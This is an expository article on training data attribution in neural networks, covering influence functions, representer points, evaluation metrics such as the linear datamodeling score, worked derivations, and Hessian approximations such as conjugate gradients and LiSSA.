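# Influence functions and representer point selection: tracing a neural network's predictions to its training examples

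## Asking which training examples are behind a prediction

Training data attribution gives each training example a score for its contribution to one particular output of the trained model. Engineers use the scores for tasks such as finding mislabelled data and tracing a language model's false statements to training examples. Influence functions and representer point selection are two ways of computing these scores. An influence function estimates how the output would change if one example counted for slightly more or less in training. Representer point selection rewrites the output as a sum with one term for each training example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that score single words, groups of examples or whole data sources, but the individual example is the usual unit.

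The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing, illustrates the problem of tracing a model's output to its training examples. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) gave several language models snippets of old microbiology papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The words first ran together when someone scanned two papers from the 1950s and the software joined text across a column break, as a software engineer had already suspected, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Snoswell and colleagues compared what is publicly known about the models' training sets and concluded that the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, an enormous scrape of web pages. Their comparison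 could not narrow the source any further. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes, and nobody has shown which of its pages GPT-3 learned the phrase from.

### How training works

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged in successive layers. An image classifier turns pixels into a probability for each label. A language model turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer: a probability of 0.6 costs 0.51, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ small:

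$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Many training objectives also include a penalty on large parameters (regularisation, or weight decay).

The gradient of the loss is a list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a saved copy of the parameters is a checkpoint. Each training example therefore affects the model by pushing the parameters against its own gradient whenever its batch comes up.

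Curvature describes how quickly those slopes change as the parameters move. At the end of a complete training run, the slopes from all the examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the parameters must shift until the slopes cancel again. They move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves steeply. If the loss is strictly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), it has a single minimum, and any sufficiently long training run ends there. Logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier, has a strictly convex loss when its objective includes a regularisation penalty. Neural networks generally do not, which causes much of the later trouble with attribution.

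### The leave-one-out effect

Call the input and output whose origin is in question the query, $q$. The leave-one-out effect of training example $i$ is the query's loss under a model trained without that example, minus its loss under the model trained on everything:

$$\Delta_i(q)=L(q,\theta_{-i})-L(q,\theta)$$

A positive value means the example helped. If dropping it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.5, the effect is 0.18. One can also measure the change in the prediction instead of the loss.

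Leave-one-out effects are simple to define but impractical to measure for all but small models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), the paper that brought influence functions to deep learning, used a misclassified handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, as one of its queries. The classifier had 55,000 training images, so measuring every leave-one-out effect would have taken 55,000 retrainings. The retrained models could be reused for other queries, but even one extra training run is expensive for a large language model.

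Retraining once per example is also not enough. Training starts from random parameters and uses batches in random order, so the same data set can yield different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution methods traditionally ignored this. In an experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), pairs of short training runs that differed only by a slight change to one initial weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of their predictions. Variation of that size can easily hide the effect of one image among tens of thousands. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports a statistical test of leave-one-out effects on the complete MNIST set, using 50 checkpoints from ten random seeds (the numbers that fix each run's random choices).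 The average p-value was 0.761, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as a detectable effect.

Averaging over many seeds makes the effect visible again, but it requires many training runs. In a validation experiment, *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on large-scale attribution, measured the leave-one-out effects of 50 text sequences on GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards, with a training set of only 1,024 sequences. With 50 seeds, this took 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences the same way would have taken 51,250.

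### What "responsible for" can mean

Suppose a false sentence appears word for word on a hundred pages of a training set. A model trained without one of these pages will very probably still repeat the sentence, so each page's leave-one-out effect is close to zero. Yet every page contains the sentence, and any scheme that divides the output among the training examples would give each page a share. Whether a page is "responsible" depends on which of three questions one is asking.

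The counterfactual question is how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without the example. The leave-one-out effect is that change by definition, and influence functions estimate it without retraining. This is the right question for someone who wants to repair a model by deleting data, although in the case of the hundred pages they would have to ask about removing the whole group.

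Representer point selection writes a network's raw output, before the final softmax step turns it into probabilities, as a sum over training examples. The sum describes the model as it stands. Deleting an example with a large term would not necessarily subtract exactly that amount from the output, because retraining on the remaining examples would change their terms too.

A search engine can find training examples that resemble or contain the answer without consulting the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates corroborative sources, which support an output and need not come from the training data, from contributive sources, which influenced the model to produce it. A lawyer checking a machine-written filing needs corroborative sources, but these are of little help to an engineer asking why the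 filing contains an invented rule, who needs contributive ones.

The answers do differ in practice. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made their classifier less likely to recognise another 7, and a photograph of a dog that helped a different network classify a fish correctly. A similar problem occurs with text. A model might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a page that mentions only Honolulu, an example from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022). A search for the literal statement would miss that page.

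### Origins in statistics

Statisticians studied the effect of deleting an observation decades before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. The jackknife estimates the variance and bias of a statistic by recomputing it with one observation omitted at a time. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, observed that omitting an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero. He proposed reducing its weight only slightly and taking the limit as the reduction approaches zero. This replaces deletion with a derivative, which one can often compute without recomputing the statistic. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the same derivative to judge how robust an estimator is.

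Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far deleting one data point moves the fitted coefficients. He showed that this can be calculated exactly from the full fit, without running a separate regression for every point. His first example used economic data for the years 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest residual, after scaling each residual by its standard error, was 1956, but removing 1951 would have changed the fit far more, moving the coefficients to the edge of their 35 percent confidence region. He also gave a version that measures the change in the prediction at a chosen input, which is very nearly the leave-one-out effect on a query. Neural networks have no such exact formula, so researchers have to estimate the effect and check their estimates.

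### How researchers grade the scores

**Correlation with leave-one-out retraining** is the most direct check. Researchers choose a few examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and compare the measured changes with the predicted ones. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the measured changes plotted against the predicted ones fall on a rising straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their rank orders. Koh and Liang tested the 500 images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified digit, whereas the *LoRIF* experiment chose its 50 removals at random before computing any scores. Examples with the largest predicted influence are more likely to have effects that stand out from the noise, but testing only these cannot reveal influential examples that the method missed.

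**The linear datamodeling score** (LDS) tests an attribution method by removing many training examples at once instead of one. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *TRAK* because measuring ground-truth effects takes so much computation and judging the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective. To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS for a query is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the trained models' measured outputs on that query, and papers report the average over many queries.

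Take four training examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −3 for some query, and four subsets of two:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of the correct answer after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 3 |
| A and D | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| C and D | −2 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

Two of the subsets have swapped ranks, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

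Multiplying all four scores by a hundred would leave the result at 0.8. A high LDS therefore shows that a method ranks outcomes well, but not that it gets the size of any effect right. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes this limitation of rank correlation. Adding up scores also cannot capture interactions, such as two examples that matter only together. In one of the paper's comparisons, a predictor of retraining outcomes reached a correlation of 0.738 when researchers used its predictions directly, and 0.386 when they used only its additive scores.

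The measurement still takes a lot of computation. The experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets with several seeds for each. Training noise also lowers the LDS of every method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how much of the variance in a query's output comes from the random seed and how much from the choice of subset. The median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43 for an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.39 for GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 articles and 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. Under the paper's formula for the Pearson version of the score, a perfect method would get about 0.48 at the CIFAR-10 ratio with one run per subset, and about 0.77 with five. An uncorrected LDS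 of 0.4 is therefore a better result on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI.

**Recovery of corrupted examples** is a test that needs no retraining. Researchers corrupt part of the training set, train on it, and see how soon the corrupted examples turn up when they inspect the data in order of score. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 percent of a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, and ranked each email by its estimated influence on its own loss. Checking in that order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) write in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that researchers adopted such tests partly because influence estimates matched leave-one-out retraining so badly in neural networks. They consider the signal from these tests too indirect to guide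 improvements to the estimates. A mislabelled email is also unusual, and a method may be good at finding unusual examples without being able to trace an ordinary prediction.

Researchers usually use **retrieval precision** to evaluate methods that trace a language model's facts to training examples. Akyürek and colleagues found facts that a model did not yet know, trained it further on sentences stating them, and treated those sentences as the true sources. A method ranks candidate sentences for each query. Precision at 50 is the share of the top 50 that are true sources, and recall at 50 is the share of the true sources that are in the top 50. If there are ten true sources and five are in the top 50, precision is 0.1 and recall is 0.5. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across queries, of one divided by the position of the first true source. If that position is first for one query and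 fourth for another, the mean reciprocal rank is 0.625.

Attribution methods are usually compared with BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 often outperforms them by a wide margin. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, includes a test with 285 facts and ten supporting examples for each. On this test, BM25 reached a recall at 50 of 0.780, while influence scores for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, computed with the EK-FAC approximation, reached 0.132.

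The gap may mean that the influence estimates are poor, or it may come from how the benchmark defines a true source. The benchmark counts a sentence as a source if it states the fact, but a sentence can state a fact without having taught it to the model, for instance because the model had largely learned it already. To remove both this problem and the advantage of shared wording, Akyürek and colleagues built a second data set around numbered, made-up entities, with several ways of writing each name. The attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on that data set.

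## The influence function, derived and worked through

An influence function applies Jaeckel's small change in weight to one training example of a trained model. Calculus gives the rate at which the parameters change with that weight. The estimated effect of removing the example assumes that this rate stays constant as the weight falls to zero.

### The derivation

Let $J$ be the training objective, including any regularisation penalty, and let $\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now put an extra weight $\varepsilon$ on training example $z_i$ and minimise again:

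$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\,\big[J(\vartheta)+\varepsilon\,L(z_i,\vartheta)\big]$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, this gives $\theta$. Every example has a weight of $1/n$ in $J$, so setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes $z_i$ and gives $\theta_{-i}$, the parameters trained without it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives the optimality condition:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

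Let $\delta=\theta(\varepsilon)-\theta$ be the shift in the parameters. As long as $\delta$ is small, one can approximate each gradient at the new parameters by its value at the old ones plus the second derivatives times $\delta$. The second derivatives of $J$ form the Hessian $H$, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter that describes the curvature of the training loss. The condition becomes

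$$\nabla J(\theta)+H\delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2L(z_i,\theta)\,\delta\approx 0$$

The term $\nabla J(\theta)$ is zero because $\theta$ minimises $J$. The term at the far right multiplies two small quantities, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so a first-order calculation leaves it out. Solving what remains for the shift gives

$$\delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

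The inverse Hessian converts an example's gradient into a change in the parameters by dividing by the curvature in each direction. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, uses a very similar expression to analyse exact deletion in linear models, and notes that an example changes the fit most when its gradient lines up with directions of lower curvature.

Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ gives an estimate of how deleting $z_i$ shifts the parameters, $\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$. By the chain rule, a small parameter shift changes the query's loss by roughly the query's gradient dotted with the shift.

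$$L(q,\theta_{-i})-L(q,\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

Any other quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters can replace the query's loss. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) mentions the model's raw output scores as one option. To trace a numerical prediction, one uses its gradient.

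### Which sign means "helpful"

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training example, so the influence score leaves it out:

$$\mathcal I(z_i,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

A positive score means that the example helps: removing it should raise the query's loss. This matches the sign of the leave-one-out effect.

Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they define influence as the derivative with respect to added weight. This keeps the minus sign from the derivation, so their positive values mark harmful examples. In their validation plots they multiply by $-1/n$, which restores the sign for deletion. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, start from deletion and mention the sign change in a footnote. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, also define influence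 by removal, although they note that statisticians usually mean the effect of adding weight. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking each paper's sign convention first.

The meaning of a positive score also depends on which label is used in the query's loss. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, use the label the model predicted rather than the correct one. If the model is wrong, a high score then means that the training example supports the wrong prediction.

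### What the derivation assumes

The parameters must be at a true minimum. Otherwise $\nabla J(\theta)$ is not zero, and part of the shift after a deletion comes from unfinished training. Koh and Liang show that close to a minimum this part is roughly the same whichever example one deletes, so comparisons between examples still make sense.

The loss must also be twice differentiable, and the Hessian must be positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upwards in every direction from $\theta$. If the second derivative is zero in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. This can happen even when the loss has only one minimum. For example, the function $\theta^4$ has a single minimum, at zero, where its second derivative is also zero.

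Regularised logistic regression meets all of these conditions, but neural networks usually do not. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a network's Hessian is often singular or has negative curvature, and that training rarely runs to convergence. Practitioners therefore use damping, which adds a small positive number to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This makes the inverse exist but also changes what the formula estimates. Even when a network is at a proper minimum, the derivation only describes how that minimum moves, and a new training run from random parameters may end up in a different one.

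### A three-point example

Take the training points $(x,y)=(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$ and the model $y=\theta x$, a line through the origin with a single parameter. The objective is one third of the summed half squared errors plus a penalty of half $\theta^2$:

$$J(\theta)=\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac12(y_i-\theta x_i)^2+\frac12\theta^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\frac13(14\theta-23)+\theta=0$, where 14 is the sum of the $x_i^2$ and 23 is the sum of the $x_iy_i$. The fit is therefore $\theta=23/17\approx1.35$. The Hessian is a single number, $14/3+1=17/3$.

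The query is the prediction at $x=2$, which is $46/17\approx2.71$. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 2. The third point lies above the line by $6-3\times23/17=33/17$, so the gradient of its loss is $-3\times33/17=-99/17$. The estimated change in the prediction after deleting it is

$$\frac13\times2\times\frac{3}{17}\times\left(-\frac{99}{17}\right)\approx-0.69$$

If the two remaining points keep their weights of 1/3, the condition for an exact refit is $\frac13(5\theta-5)+\theta=0$, which gives $\theta=5/8$ and a prediction of 1.25. The prediction drops by 1.46, more than twice the estimate.

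| Deleted point | Gradient of its loss | Leverage | Estimated change in the prediction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.35 | 1/17 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 4/17 | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| (3, 6) | −5.82 | 9/17 | −0.69 | −1.46 |

The estimates have the right signs and are in the right order, but they are too small in magnitude, especially for the third point. This is because the derivation left out the change in curvature when a point is deleted. Without the third point, the Hessian falls from 17/3 to 8/3, so the same gradient moves the parameter 17/8 times as far, which gives $-0.69\times17/8=-1.46$.

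Statisticians describe this with the leverage of a point, which is the share of the curvature that comes from that point. The third point's leverage is $(9/3)/(17/3)=9/17$, and dividing the estimate by $1-9/17$ gives the exact answer. The residuals show the same problem. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses a classical identity from linear regression: a point's residual in the full fit equals its residual in the fit without it, times one minus its leverage. The identity holds here too. A line fitted without the third point misses it by 4.13, while the full fit misses it by only 1.94, because the point pulls the line towards itself. The influence formula uses the smaller residual and so underestimates the point's effect.

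If we instead add a second copy of the third point, the estimate is too large rather than too small. Grosse and colleagues note that adding an example and removing one have equal and opposite effects to first order, so the estimate is +0.69. The exact change is only +0.45, because the extra copy makes the loss steeper.

The exact figures also depend on how deleting an example changes the weights of the others. Cui divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ after a deletion, so the loss is still an average over the remaining examples. With weights of 1/2 for the two remaining points and the full penalty, the prediction changes by −1.28 instead of −1.46. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so deleting the third point also deletes a third of the penalty. This gives the same refitted line as Cui's version, with an estimate of −0.53.

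**Measuring influence on a query's loss adds a further error.** The prediction is a straight-line function of $\theta$, so the chain rule added no error above, but the loss is curved. Suppose the correct answer at $x=2$ is 2. The model's prediction of 2.71 is too high and gives a loss of 0.25. The third point has an influence score of −1.45, and dividing this by three predicts that deleting the point would lower the loss by 0.48, which is impossible because the loss cannot fall below zero. Deleting the point actually moves the prediction past the target, to 1.25, and raises the loss slightly to 0.28. The score correctly identifies the third point as harmful, in the sense that giving it slightly less weight would lower the loss, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of deleting the point entirely.

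### How much the leverage matters in larger data sets

Removing a third of the data is a drastic change. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so the average leverage is $p/n$, and a penalty lowers that average. When there are many more examples than parameters, deleting one example hardly changes the Hessian.

The Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data, is more accurate. It is exact for a quadratic loss such as the one above and approximate for logistic regression, though Pregibon had found it remarkably accurate there by 1981. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow in logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and $p$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For a single deletion, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the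 refitted parameters is of order $p/n^2$ for the Newton step and $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence estimate. The deletion moves the parameters by about $\sqrt p/n$, so the relative error of the influence estimate is of order $p/n$, the same as the average leverage.

The Newton step needs a new inverse for every deletion. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid this by dividing each ordinary estimate by one minus the example's leverage, which requires the inverse Hessian only once. In logistic regression, the leverage of example $i$ is $\frac1n\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability. They tested this on a classifier for trucks and cars with 9,600 training images and 2,048 features. They added a mislabelled test image to the training data and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that same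 image. The ordinary estimates tended to be too small, while the rescaled ones were much closer. On a set of dog and fish photographs with more features than images, ordinary influence was accurate only under strong regularisation, though in that test they removed groups of images.

Underestimation matters less if you only want a ranking. It still distorts the order when examples differ in leverage, because it shrinks the scores of unusual, high-leverage examples the most.

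### What the formula adds to plain similarity

One might try to find the responsible examples simply by looking for training inputs that resemble the query. Logistic regression shows exactly how an influence score differs from this. With labels $y$ of −1 or 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of $\sigma(y\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Substituting the gradients into the formula gives the expression that Koh and Liang derived, here with the sign for deletion:

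$$\mathcal I(z,q)=y_q\,y\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y_q\theta^\top x_q)\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\;\cdot\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x$$

The product $y_qy$ is 1 if the training example and the query have the same label, and −1 otherwise. The factor $\sigma(-y_q\theta^\top x_q)$ depends only on the query, so it does not affect the ranking of training examples. Plain similarity would keep only $y_qy$ and the dot product $x_q^\top x$, omitting the training example's own factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ and the inverse Hessian.

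The influence includes a training-loss factor, $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$, which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the training example. It is 0.01 for an example the model classifies correctly with 99 percent confidence and 0.4 for one it classifies correctly with 60 percent confidence. If the two inputs are otherwise equally relevant, the harder example has 40 times the influence. In Cui's analysis of classification with simulated data, examples close to the boundary between the classes likewise move the parameters most on average.

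The other is the inverse Hessian, which can change the sign. Suppose images have only two pixels, which are nearly always bright or dark together. The Hessian might then have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it (the overall scale does not matter here). Let the query be $(1,\,0.2)$ and a training image with the same label be $(0.2,\,1)$. Their dot product is 0.4, so plain similarity counts the training image as helpful. But $x_q^\top H^{-1}x$ is about −2.8. The other images constrain the sum of the two weights tightly but their difference only loosely, so the parameters move mainly along the difference, where the two images have opposite signs. The sum direction contributes about +0.4 to the total, and the difference direction contributes −3.2.

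The same effect explains why the image of a 7 made Koh and Liang's classifier, which separates handwritten 1s from 7s, less likely to recognise another 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared to help with a query 7 and every 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s. When they left out the training-loss factor instead, many images with almost no influence received high scores.

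The two factors also matter together. Dorseuil and colleagues study attacks that infer whether a particular example was in the training set, using the fact that a model has a lower loss on examples it has seen. For linear regression, they show that the expected gap between an example's loss when it is left out of training and when it is included is, to first order, proportional to its squared error under the true model times a measure of how far its input lies from the bulk of the data. The gap is therefore small both for an unusual input that the model can fit easily and for an ordinary input that it fits badly.

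### Altering an example instead of deleting it

The same derivation covers a different counterfactual, in which the training example stays but its content changes. Koh and Liang take a weight of $\varepsilon$ away from the original example $z$ and give it to the altered version $z'$. When $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/n$, the replacement is complete. The estimated parameter change is

$$-\frac1n\,H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z',\theta)-\nabla L(z,\theta)\big]$$

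Only the weight varies gradually, so the change to the content, such as replacing a word or flipping a label, can be as abrupt as one likes.

In the three-point example, changing the third label from 6 to 5 raises the gradient of that point's loss by 3. The estimated change in $\theta$ is $-3/17$, which lowers the prediction at $x=2$ by 0.35. Refitting gives exactly the same answer, because the curvature of the squared error does not depend on the labels. It does depend on the inputs, so the estimate is no longer exact if we instead change the third input from 3 to 2 and keep its label at 6. The estimated change in the prediction is then +0.09, and the true change is +0.13.

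For very small changes to a continuous input, such as the brightness of a pixel, a derivative with respect to the input can replace the difference between the two gradients. This gives each input feature its own score and shows which parts of a training example matter for the query. Koh and Liang also used it to design barely visible changes to training images that make the model misclassify a chosen test image. The derivative is unreliable for larger changes. For example, moving the third input from 3 to 2 would give an estimate of +0.25, almost twice the true change.

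### Koh and Liang's validation in 2017

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. In their test with the misclassified digit and 500 removals, the classifier was a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely. With about seven images per parameter and a penalty, the average leverage is below 0.15, so a typical image was unlikely to produce the kind of large error seen in the three-point example.

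They then tested the formula on a loss without the required derivatives. A linear support vector machine is a classifier that minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is proportional to the example's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at $s=1$. Its second derivative is zero on both, so only the penalty contributes to the Hessian. As the boundary moves, examples near the kink start or stop contributing to the gradient, which limits how far the parameters move. The Hessian omits this effect, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletion.

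Koh and Liang repaired this by calculating influence with a rounded version of the loss:

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s,t)=t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big)$$

The smaller $t$ is, the closer the smooth loss comes to the original hinge. Koh and Liang kept the parameters trained with the original loss and used the smooth version only to calculate influence. For the 100 most influential training images, the influence estimates had a correlation with actual retraining of 0.95 at $t=0.001$ and 0.91 at $t=0.1$. Many neural networks contain similar kinks, and they suggested smoothing these in the same way when calculating influence.

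The hardest test used a convolutional neural network, a type of network for images. To make retraining practical, the network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on 10 percent of MNIST. It had still not converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite either, so the calculation included damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

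That figure did much to suggest that influence functions could work for neural networks, but the test favoured them. After removing each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the trained network for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from random parameters. This keeps the new parameters near the old ones, where the formula is most likely to be accurate. Bae and colleagues later found that influence functions closely matched retraining for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

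The network's small size also made the calculation manageable. The Hessian for its 2,616 parameters has about 6.8 million entries, which fit easily in a computer's memory. The Hessian for a model with a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries.

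## Approximating the inverse Hessian in large networks

Computing influence scores directly requires forming and inverting the Hessian. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, forming it takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, because every example contributes to all $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$. For a network with a billion parameters, inversion would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, or more than 30,000 years on a machine performing $10^{15}$ operations a second.

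The score does not require the inverse itself, only the inverse multiplied by one gradient. This inverse-Hessian-vector product is

$$s_q=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta)$$

The score of each training example is then the dot product of $s_q$ with that example's gradient. Applying the inverse Hessian to the training gradients instead would give the same scores, but it would take one inverse-Hessian-vector product per training example rather than one per query. The methods below approximate $s_q$ in different ways.

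### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying it by a vector $v$ therefore gives the rate at which the gradient changes along $v$:

$$Hv=\frac{d}{dr}\nabla J(\theta+rv)\Big|_{r=0}=\nabla\big(\nabla J(\theta)^\top v\big)$$

The expression on the right is the gradient of a single number, the dot product of the loss gradient with a fixed $v$. Standard deep-learning software can compute it with a second backward pass through the network. This Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and it needs memory for vectors of length $p$ but not for a $p\times p$ matrix.

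This means that multiplying a vector by $H$ takes little compute, but influence functions require multiplying a vector $v$ by $H^{-1}$. Iterative solvers find this product, which is the $x$ that satisfies $Hx=v$, by multiplying by $H$ many times.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its Hessian has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9s elsewhere, the query is $(1,\,0.2)$ and the training image is $(0.2,\,1)$. The exact value of $x_q^\top H^{-1}x$ is −2.82. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Here the eigenvectors are $(1,\,1)$, which changes both weights equally and has eigenvalue 1.9, and $(1,\,-1)$, which changes them by opposite amounts and has eigenvalue 0.1.

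### Conjugate gradients

If $H$ is positive definite, the solution of $Hx=v$ is also the lowest point of the bowl $\frac12x^\top Hx-v^\top x$. The conjugate gradient method walks down this bowl. It starts at $x=0$ with a residual $r=v$ (the part of $v$ that $Hx$ does not yet account for) and a search direction $d=v$. Each step then has four parts:

1. Compute the Hessian-vector product $Hd$.
2. Move to the lowest point along $d$, by adding $a\,d$ to $x$, where $a=r^\top r/(d^\top Hd)$.
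3. Subtract $a\,Hd$ from the residual.
4. Form the next direction from the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction. The multiple makes the two directions satisfy $d_{\text{new}}^\top Hd_{\text{old}}=0$, so that the next step does not undo the last one.

In exact arithmetic this takes at most $p$ steps, and a good approximation often takes far fewer. In the two-pixel example, the first step gives a score of +0.30, which has the wrong sign, and the second gives exactly −2.82.

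Conjugate gradients have two weaknesses in neural networks. First, the relation between successive search directions holds only if every step uses the same $H$, so each Hessian-vector product should be computed over the full training set. Estimating it from random batches disturbs the search. Second, the solver has to stop if it meets negative curvature. When $d^\top Hd$ is negative, the quadratic being minimised has no lowest point along $d$. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of models that combine images and text, reports that conjugate gradients on the raw Hessian kept running into negative curvature and ended early. The size of the largest influence score also depended on whether the limit was 10, 40 or 160 iterations, and the paper used EK-FAC instead.

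### LiSSA

Koh and Liang found it more practical to use LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which tolerates random batches. It rests on the geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, and the same holds for a matrix if its eigenvalues all lie in that range. A step size $\alpha$ scales the Hessian to fit. One then starts with $r_0=v$ and repeats

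$$r_j=v+(I-\alpha\tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian estimated on a fresh random batch. Each repetition adds one term of the series, and $\alpha r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$. To reduce the noise from the batches, LiSSA averages several such runs.

The series converges at a different speed in each direction. Each term multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$ by $1-\alpha\sigma$. With $\alpha=0.5$ in the two-pixel example, this factor is 0.05 for the sum of the weights, which has nearly converged after two terms. The factor is 0.95 for the difference of the weights, which therefore converges much more slowly.

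| Terms of the series | Share of the difference direction recovered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 14% | −0.08 |
| 10 | 40% | −0.91 |
| 50 | 92% | −2.57 |
| 100 | 99% | −2.80 |

The first term is plain similarity times $\alpha$, so stopping too soon leaves the estimate closer to plain similarity. A larger step size would speed up convergence in the slow direction, but at $\alpha=1.2$ the factor for the sum direction is −1.28, so the estimate grows without limit.

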